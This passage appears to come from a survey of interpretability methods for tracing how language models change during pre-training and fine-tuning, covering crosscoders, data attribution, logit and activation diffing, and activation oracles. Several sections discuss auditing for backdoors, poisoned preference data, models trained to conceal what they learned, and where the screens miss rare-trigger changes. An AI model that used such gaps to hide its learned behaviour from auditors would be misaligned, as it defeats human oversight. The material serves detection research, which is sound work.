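Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, traced features instead of heads. They trained crosscoders, which give several models one shared dictionary of features, on sets of two or three checkpoints from the same run. To choose the checkpoints, they looked for points where accuracy on a grammar test or the pattern of activations shifted. For Pythia 1B, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level.

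A feature can exist at a checkpoint without affecting the task, so they also estimated how far the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the feature to zero. The relative indirect effect of feature i at checkpoint c is

|IEᵢ(c)| / Σ |IEᵢ(c′)|

where IE is that estimated effect and the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, these are also its relative scores, and most of its influence comes late.

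At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features in Pythia detected particular fragments of words. One responded to "-ans", as in "vans", and its score fell from 0.53 at 1 billion tokens to 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had almost no effect at 1 billion tokens but scored 0.68 at 4 billion. One for prepositions scored 0.99 at the final checkpoint, long after accuracy had levelled off. The multilingual model BLOOM 1B also changed late in training without much change in performance. It performed about as well at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, but by the later checkpoint it shared many more of its important features across languages, especially languages with Latin scripts.

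Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the internals have stopped changing. But the relative score discards the sign of a feature's effect, so a feature that hurts at one checkpoint and helps at the next looks like one that helped at both. The score also depends on which checkpoints are compared, and a feature that mattered only at 50 billion tokens would be easy to miss in Pythia. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the middle layer, and they acknowledge that estimating effects from gradients, as they did, does not guarantee that the effects are causal.

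### When gradual growth looks sudden

A gap between checkpoints can make growth look abrupt. These are some of the readings for the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B. They include its score on Xu's attention test and its participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the head's output uses.

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction score |
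|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48 | 171.8 |
| 20.97 | 36 | 150.7 |
| 299.89 | 28 | 181.6 |

Xu dates the head to about 6 billion tokens, the first of these checkpoints at which its score passes 50. But this series has no measurements between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. In a separate check in the same paper, using different checkpoints, a head in the same model already scored 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Induction had therefore appeared after about a third as many tokens as the main series suggests. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints for each model size, so an investigator who sees a jump like this can measure the checkpoints in between.

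The participation ratio rose earlier, at 0.54 billion tokens. Xu found that it was high at or before the threshold crossing for all ten final induction heads examined. It also rises when heads specialise in other things, so it can help researchers choose which heads to watch but not identify what those heads are learning.

A cut-off can make gradual change look sudden, just as a gap between checkpoints can. Suppose 100 heads all have scores between 20 and 29 at one checkpoint and between 31 and 45 at the next. If only heads above 30 count, the count goes from 0 to 100 even though the typical score has risen by only about half. Xu used a cut-off of 30 to count attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In OLMo, they rose from 7.4% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. Steady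 growth of about 0.4 percentage points per billion tokens would give the same two readings. Xu acknowledges in the limitations that the real change may have been smoother or sharper.

Accuracy has a built-in cut-off too, because an almost correct answer counts as wrong. On ten-step problems, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of them, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%. Kendiukhov reviews a dispute over whether metrics like this only make the abilities of large models seem to appear suddenly. Some researchers found smooth progress when they switched to continuous measures, but others still found jumps. Researchers therefore need to check a sudden rise in accuracy before they accept or dismiss it.

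The best protection is to plot the raw score, add checkpoints around any jump and try several cut-offs. Xu varied the cut-off for the induction circuit from 30 to 100, and the overlap between the early and final circuits stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Knowing how high a score can get by chance also helps. When Xu measured attention to random positions in Pythia, 99% of scores were below about 2 at all five checkpoints tested. By that looser standard, 33 heads in the finished model had some preference for the induction pattern.

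### Detecting a change without knowing the mechanism

Unlike these scores, the local learning coefficient can be used without any idea of what to look for. It measures how tightly the training loss constrains a network's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour.

Take a network at a low point of the loss, and consider the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

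V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the region of weights with loss within ε of a minimum shrinks as ε decreases. For small ε, the region's volume is proportional to ε^λ, leaving out a logarithmic factor. With one weight and a loss of w², the region has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the first region 100 times narrower but the second only 10 times narrower. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, λ is d/2. In neural networks it is usually much lower, because many combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss. λ can be thought of as half the effective number of weights in use.

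Nobody can compute that volume directly for a large network. Researchers instead let the weights wander near the checkpoint under small random nudges, with a pull that keeps them close, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples. If n is a million and the loss rises by 0.01 on average, λ̂ is about 724.

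When the local learning coefficient rises between checkpoints, the network has probably added structure that the loss depends on. When it falls, the network may have found a simpler solution. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland et al., 2024) used changes in the coefficient to divide the training of a two-layer transformer into stages. The transformer first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads. The coefficient showed only when each stage began and ended, so the researchers needed ordinary mechanism scores to find out what each stage contained.

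The coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so it can easily miss a small new pathway, or an increase in one place that offsets a decrease in another. Refined versions vary only one component's weights or use only one kind of data. The estimate also depends on the size of the nudges and the strength of the pull, and the theory assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true in the middle of training. Trends measured with fixed settings are therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

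### From a pathway to its training data

Once investigators know roughly when a pathway formed, they can look for the training examples that built it. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates how much any single training document shaped a model's answer, according to Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models. Ai2 adds that these estimates are meaningful only if one can confirm that the model trained on those documents, which requires open training data.

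Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, aimed this tool at a single attention head. Their score for a training example z is

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z varies with the head's weights, and ∇f does the same for a score of the head's function, such as its attention to the right earlier token. H⁻¹, which the researchers have to approximate, corrects for the curvature of the loss. We can illustrate the formula without that correction, using a head with two weights. If ∇L(z) is (−2, 1), a training step on z moves the weights in the direction (2, −1). If ∇f is (3, 1), that movement changes the head's score in proportion to 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so training on z strengthens the head.

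Researchers applied the method to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights and scored all the training data from the period in which the heads formed. The most influential examples for induction heads were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because induction heads copy repeated patterns.

The researchers then retrained the models. When they blocked learning from the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total), the induction heads formed later or more weakly, and when they repeated those examples, the heads formed sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. But the heads in the altered runs eventually reached similar scores, and they continued to develop even when the researchers blocked 95% of the examples in the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads develop from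 the training data as a whole, and that the influential examples mainly affect how quickly they form. Filtering out those examples would not reliably prevent a mechanism that helps predict so much ordinary text.

They also calculated scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain them because of the cost, so those results are untested predictions. The method leaves out indirect effects. A training example that mainly improves a previous-token head may also help the induction head that reads from it, but the induction head's score will not include this effect.

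The choice of checkpoint for scoring the data matters. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues at Tencent (2026) used this form of attribution to choose training examples for the matching step of the induction circuit. They chose one set using scores from a checkpoint where the step was forming, and another using scores from a later checkpoint where it already worked. After 1.2 billion tokens, training on the first set gave 2.57% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than training on the second. This suggests that the half-formed circuit is a better guide to what built it than the finished one. In a longer run with a model of 1.5 billion weights, they put selected data first and reached the ordinary run's final performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They tested selecting and ordering data, but did not remove the selected data to see whether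 the circuit would still form.

### Tracing a behaviour through post-training data

In fine-tuning, investigators more often start with an unwanted behaviour than with a known circuit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies one that nobody planted. OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after direct preference optimisation (DPO) it complied with some of them if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, the DPO model complied with a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but refused the same request without the word limit.

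The researchers collected 150 prompts that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one complied with. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They then averaged these differences across the prompts to get a direction for the change in behaviour. Each example in the DPO data has a preferred and a rejected answer, so they calculated a similar difference for each example and ranked the examples by how closely it matched this direction. The examples near the top included cases where the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

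They then repeated the DPO training with altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 examples cut the harmful response rate by 63% on 120 test prompts. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples instead cut it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed, though it also slightly lowered mathematics performance. Twenty language models had generated the data, and removing all the data from the four worst models cut the rate by 84%.

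Once the researchers had the direction, ranking the data this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based influence method and about $500 for a language model judge. The two more expensive methods worked better when the researchers removed only a small number of examples, but the cheapest worked best when they removed 30,000.

This is good evidence about which data caused the behaviour but much weaker evidence about the pathway, because the ranking uses averaged activations and doesn't identify the heads or connections that recognise the formatting instruction. An investigator could look for them by comparing the original DPO model with the one retrained without the flagged examples. A component that changes during training in the original but not in the retrained model is a good candidate.

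Goodfire later tried to find such problems before training. In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), its researchers ran preference data through an interpreted model to see which concepts distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. They used base models with 8 to 70 billion weights, mostly with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had released for its Olmo 3 models. Their forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned. Ai2 says the tracing was possible because the whole process was public, including the individual answers, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes.

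One of the stranger predicted problems came from a group of examples that taught models to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A more serious group taught them to accept harmful requests in a fictional setting, and a model trained on the repaired data refused them again. Other repairs only partly worked. Models still invented more web links on sensitive topics than they had before DPO, and still flattered users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Both accounts come from interested parties, since Goodfire sells the software and Ai2 was promoting its open data.

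To test the method against a known answer, Goodfire poisoned some of the data with references to goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including on unrelated subjects. The method identified the poisoned data, and retraining with corrections removed the behavior. But a fault that appears in half of all responses is easy to find, and the test doesn't show whether the method would find a backdoor that depends on a few examples and a rare trigger.

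## Screening outputs, activations and weights for signs of change

Tracing a behaviour to its training data requires the data, but an investigator may have only the models from before and after training. The investigator can still compare the models' output scores, weights and activations before training a dictionary or tracing a circuit. These comparisons take little compute and give clues about what the model learned. They rarely identify the pathway, but they help the investigator decide what to look for and which inputs to use.

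### Small shifts in the output scores

Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token v that might follow a text x, the logit difference is

Δ(v, x) = ℓᶠᵗ(v, x) − ℓᵇᵃˢᵉ(v, x)

where ℓᶠᵗ is the fine-tuned model's logit and ℓᵇᵃˢᵉ the base model's. This can reveal a change that nobody would notice in conversation. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a million and its logit rises by 3 while the others stay where they were. Its probability is now about 20 in a million. The model will still almost never mention cake at that point, but the difference is easy to measure.

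In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each token position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then report the tokens that appear on the most lists. Averaging the logit differences instead gave noisy lists or nothing useful.

One test model was a copy of Qwen3 1.7B trained on documents full of false baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer. On texts unrelated to baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. The logit for "Applied", a much less relevant word, also rose at 20,179 positions, but only by 0.67 on average. Fine-tuning evidently shifts many logits slightly, so a rise at two-thirds of positions is weak evidence of what the model was trained on.

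The method needs no access to weights or activations. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because at any one position they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The two models must share a tokenizer. Some commercial services return only the top few tokens, and the two models' lists may barely overlap.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained to conceal what it had learned. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, were both near the top. The chocolate claim was that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, however unsuitable. The Kotlin claim was that reward models penalise a feature of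 the language called nullable types, which nobody could guess from the token. Kocher and colleagues had the list of claims when they looked for matches. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin" among tokens such as "in" and "at" and have to work out which ones mattered.

The results depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced many colour words, which match a claim that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour. School mathematics problems produced the word "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities. Neither subject stood out on the English web text.

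### Separating two fine-tuning topics

A single list of tokens mixes together everything the model learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. They keep only the largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones,

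M ≈ WH

in which no entry is negative. Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of weights on tokens, and W records how strongly each topic is present at each position.

Here is a made-up example with three positions and four tokens.

| | cake | oven | script | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Position 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the four tokens appears at two positions, so counting positions would rank them equally. But "cake" and "oven" always rise together, as do "script" and "code". Two topics, (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3), reproduce the table exactly. Position 1 contains only the first topic, position 2 only the second, and position 3 both.

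The test used a model trained on both the false baking advice and false facts about comments in Python code. The researchers set the number of topics to five. One topic contained baking and cookery words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, apparently because the training documents had headings in capitals. The last two also grouped tokens by form, such as lower-case word endings. "Cake" also appeared in the programming topic and at least two of the others. The topics were distinct enough to reveal both subjects, but the investigator has to choose the number of topics, and some will describe the formatting of the training documents.

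### The size and rank of the weight change

If the two models have the same architecture, an investigator can subtract one set of weights from the other. Any resulting matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1. Each piece reads the input along the direction vᵢ and writes along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The rank of the change is the number of pieces whose strength is not zero, and its size is usually taken to be √(Σ σᵢ²).

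The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, which also depends on the input. For an activation x, piece i of the change adds σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the layer's output. Suppose one piece has strength 10 and another has strength 0.5. If ordinary text gives v·x = 0.01 for the first and 4 for the second, the first adds a vector of length 0.1 and the second adds one of length 2, which is 20 times as long. If a rare phrase raises v·x to 4 for the first piece, it adds a vector of length 40, so a large weight change can do almost nothing until a particular input triggers it. A contribution of any size matters only if later layers respond to its direction.

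The rank of a weight change can also be misleading. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 weight changes with a rank of just 1 in each matrix. Each change makes a model bring up one subject, such as American basketball, when the prompt starts with a particular code, so even a change of the lowest possible rank can hold a backdoor. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, may nudge a matrix slightly in every direction, which produces a change of full rank. If the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has one piece of strength 3 and 4,095 of strength 0.1, the strong piece makes up only 18% of the change's squared size, but it is still the first one to examine.

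What subtraction can settle is which layers training left alone. Any new activity in those layers must come from further upstream.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model's activations can give away what it trained on even when it is reading something unrelated. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, starts by running both models on 10,000 texts from a general pre-training collection. It takes the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and averages over the texts:

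δⱼ = average of (hᶠᵗⱼ − hᵇᵃˢᵉⱼ), for j = 1 to 5

Averaging mostly cancels out differences that depend on the particular text. The five average vectors therefore show how fine-tuning shifts the activations regardless of the input.

The next step is to read each vector as tokens, which can be done in two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as the network's final activation and uses the output matrix to score every token. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats unrelated words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output tokens for whatever the vector represents. Another language model selects the scale that gives the most coherent list of tokens. This selection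 favours readable lists, so it is important to compare the results with those from ordinary average activations, which gave far fewer relevant tokens.

Finally, the researchers steer the fine-tuned model by adding αδⱼ to its activations at every position while it answers 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They use the largest α that leaves the text coherent. When steered, a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers wrote about cat coffee, and one that had trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks.

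The test covered 33 model organisms built from 7 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and kind of organism.

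To test whether these readings were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A description could earn a 2 with little more than the right subject but had to include some of the specifics to earn a 4.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
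|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These figures are the basis for the paper's claim that the readings make an agent more than twice as good at naming the broad objective and over 30 times better on specific details. The second ratio is sensitive to small changes in the chat agent's score, which is close to zero. In a single run with a weaker agent, the gap was 60% to 6%, or tenfold. The advantage itself seems reliable, because it persisted with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and the language models that graded the answers largely agreed with one another.

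### Why narrow fine-tuning is an easy test

The authors warn against using these results to predict how well the method would work on ordinary fine-tuned models. They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context, without learning when cake is relevant.

To test this, they removed the lean. While the fine-tuned model was running, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

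h = hᶠᵗ + P(hᵇᵃˢᵉ − hᶠᵗ), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the lean were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but no more so than when the researchers replaced the activations along control directions.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 false-fact ones weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the weaker trace. The harmful-advice models are more worrying, because mixing in ordinary chat weakened their traces but left much of the misaligned behaviour.

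Broad training left even fewer readable traces. Minder and colleagues found almost none when they compared three pre-trained models with their chat versions, although chat training changes a model's behaviour far more than training on a few false facts about cake does. The closest thing to a trace was a set of Chinese phrases in one model, such as "on this basis". Three image-and-text models trained on food, medical or satellite pictures fell in between, with faint traces that sometimes let an agent describe the training.

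Much of the research on model diffing uses narrow model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a specific trait, because the experimenters know what trait they trained in. A method that does well on them may only be detecting a constant bias that real post-training rarely leaves. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data while making sure that the organism still learns its trait.

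Diff Mining works better with mixed data, at least on the baking model. On mixes ranging from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as baking documents, it found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and led to better descriptions from the agent. However, the comparison covered only one family of model organisms and used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative. Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so the comparison did not come from a rival group. As the share of ordinary text increased, Diff Mining often also promoted pornographic words, possibly because web text brought back vocabulary that earlier training had suppressed. An investigator could easily mistake those words for the purpose of the fine-tuning.

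### Asking a model to describe activations

Lists of tokens take some interpreting, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to take another model's activations as part of their prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector v, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, v is added to the activation h at the placeholder:

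h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones the activations came from. None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model, yet the oracles could recover some of what models had learned from fine-tuning. On models that hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models with a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

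An investigator can also give an oracle the difference between two models' activations and ask what changed. On models trained on harmful advice, this did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. But the formula above divides v by its length, so the oracle receives a tiny difference at the same strength as a huge one. Its answer may describe what changed without indicating whether the change was large enough to matter.

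An oracle that identifies the secret word 21% of the time gives no warning when it is wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating when to trust an oracle. Asking for a numerical confidence rating gave no useful signal for any of the four oracles tested. When the auditor could list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free-text answers, the most reliable guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

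*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes "text inversion", in which an oracle works out the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that, as any reader of the text could. It also criticises one of the original training datasets for encouraging vagueness and guesses. Subtracting the base model's activations should help with text inversion, because both models were given the same text, but it doesn't help when the oracle misses something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle being able to put it into words, and that oracles that are fine-tuned further can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

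Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), add a built-in check by training two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must carry information about the original, though some of its statements may still be false.

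*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) applies the idea to pairs of models and counts false alarms. It reports that the descriptions rarely named a word belonging to a different model organism, except for "book" and "song". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" came up in 40% of the descriptions for unrelated organisms, which helps explain why the method appeared to do so well on the "book" organism itself. Suppose 1 model in 20 has "book" as its secret word, and the method mentions "book" for 80% of those models. Then out of 1,000 models, 40 mentions would be correct and 380 would be false, so a mention of "book" would be right less than 10% of the time.

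### Asking a model to describe its own weight changes

Goel and colleagues created their 4,760 hidden topics to train an extra LoRA adapter that makes a modified model describe its own weight changes. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the topics. An investigator adds it to a modified model and asks, "What topic were you trained on?" On the 100 held-out topics, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, and the investigator did not have to supply the trigger. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

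That is impressive, because most other screens depend on the behaviour leaving some trace on ordinary text. But when the researchers trained adapters to name the trigger instead, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, where random guessing would have found about one in 1,000. Adapters also failed to transfer between tasks. One trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news stories a model had trained on, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. To use the method, an investigator currently needs thousands of examples of the kind of change they are looking for, and real fine-tuning often makes many kinds of change at once.

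### What a clean result rules out

A screen may find nothing because it measures the wrong layer. The Activation Difference Lens usually compares activations at the middle layer, which depend only on the layers up to that point. If training changed only the upper half of the network, the difference there will be exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. The lens will also miss a change that pushes activations one way on half the texts and the opposite way on the other half, because the average difference is zero.

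Diff Mining uses the final output, so it covers changes in every layer, but it favours changes that show up often. In the test with 52 false claims, even the 52nd token on the list was among the most boosted at 7% of positions. A token that rises only after a rare trigger would have a far lower percentage, even if the trigger appeared in the sample. Running the screen on several kinds of text makes it more likely to detect behaviours tied to a language or subject, but won't help much with behaviours triggered by a secret password.

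If the screen finds nothing, that is reasonable evidence against a strong, constant bias towards one subject, provided the screen passes a positive control. For this control, the investigator can fine-tune copies of the base model on a known subject, mixing in more ordinary text each time, and note when the screen stops detecting the subject. If the screen detects it in an equal mixture but misses it when there is twice as much ordinary text, then finding nothing in the real model is no evidence against changes as faint as the one it missed. The planted change should also resemble the suspected one, including any trigger that activates it.

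## Finding features that only the trained model has

A screen may suggest that a model was trained on documents about baking, but it does not identify the internal features that carry the change. Training a separate SAE on each model requires matching two lists of features that are ordered differently and divide up the same concepts differently. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list for both models.

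### One dictionary with two sets of directions

The investigator runs the same text through both models and records the activation at one layer of each, hᵇᵃˢᵉ and hᶠᵗ, for every token. The crosscoder's encoder reads the two activations together and computes one strength for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ·hᵇᵃˢᵉ + eⱼᶠᵗ·hᶠᵗ + bⱼ)

The vectors e determine what the latent responds to, and b sets how easily it fires. Both models share the strength fⱼ, but the decoder has a separate direction for each model:

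ĥᵇᵃˢᵉ = cᵇᵃˢᵉ + Σ fⱼdⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ

ĥᶠᵗ = cᶠᵗ + Σ fⱼdⱼᶠᵗ

where the c's are constants. If a latent fires with strength 2, the crosscoder adds 2dᵇᵃˢᵉ to its copy of the base model's activation and 2dᶠᵗ to its copy of the fine-tuned model's. A concept that both models represent should need both directions. One that only the fine-tuned model represents should need only dᶠᵗ.

Training minimises the errors in the two copies plus a sparsity penalty:

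‖hᵇᵃˢᵉ − ĥᵇᵃˢᵉ‖² + ‖hᶠᵗ − ĥᶠᵗ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶠᵗ‖)

The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise reduce it for nothing, by halving every strength and doubling every direction.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, describe this as joining the two activation vectors end to end and training an SAE on the result, apart from some minor details. One of those details, how the penalty is calculated, is important for model diffing. An SAE on the joined vectors would treat the two directions as one long vector. If their lengths are 1 and 0.1, the long vector has length √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the shorter direction adds only about 0.005 to the penalty. The crosscoder adds the lengths separately and gets 1.1, so the shorter direction adds 0.1, about 20 times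 as much. Training the crosscoder therefore tends to eliminate a direction that contributes little. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, the joined version does not produce features that belong to just one model.

A crosscoder can even compare models with different architectures, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

### Sorting latents by length

After training, the investigator compares the lengths of each latent's two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

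Δ = ½ × [(‖dᶠᵗ‖ − ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) / max(‖dᶠᵗ‖, ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) + 1]

which is 0 if only the base model has a direction, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model has one. They call latents from 0 to 0.1 base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0.9 to 1 chat-only, because their fine-tuned model was a chat model. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Latents that fall between these bands belong to no group.

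When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the latents formed three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one specific to each. The model-specific clusters each had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. Kissane and colleagues found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model. Of their 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat-specific latents fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant begins its reply.

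The score compares only the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, so it can miss a change of direction. A latent whose two directions are equally long but perpendicular scores exactly 0.5, even though it adds entirely different things to the two models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. An investigator who looks only at the chat-only cluster will miss these latents.

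### How an old feature can look new

Minder and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Activation Difference Lens, noticed that the penalty can produce chat-only latents for concepts the base model also has. They describe two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model and the penalty pushes its base direction to zero. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and its directions have true lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If λ is 0.3, keeping the base direction at its full length adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the penalty, while removing it adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the reconstruction error. A length of zero gives the lowest total loss, so training removes the direction and the latent's score becomes 1, even though the base model has the feature. The feature's contribution there becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

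In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose the base and chat models both represent the concept with a direction of length 1. A single shared latent firing with strength α adds a penalty of λα(1 + 1) to the loss. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together add the same penalty, λα(1 + 0) + λα(0 + 1). Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so nothing in the loss favours the shared latent. The split version makes it look as if training deleted one feature and created another.

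Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that in Anthropic's comparisons the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, often about similar subjects. They reproduced this with artificial data by giving both models the same features but making some of them rarely fire in both models at the same time. Some of the exclusive features in the real comparisons were probably also old concepts that had started firing at different times, though Kissane and colleagues did not find equal numbers in Gemma.

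### Checking whether a latent is really new

Minder and colleagues' check, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations. For each token i, one takes a target vector yᵢ and finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that fits the targets best:

β = Σ fᵢ(dᶠᵗ·yᵢ) / (‖dᶠᵗ‖² Σ fᵢ²)

The calculation uses two kinds of target. The target for detecting shrinkage is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the latent is absent from the base model, β should be about 0 for that model and about 1 for the chat model. The error ratio is the base β divided by the chat β. The target for detecting decoupling is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the activation. With this target, a high β for the base model means that other latents are reconstructing the same concept, and the base β divided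 by the chat β is the reconstruction ratio.

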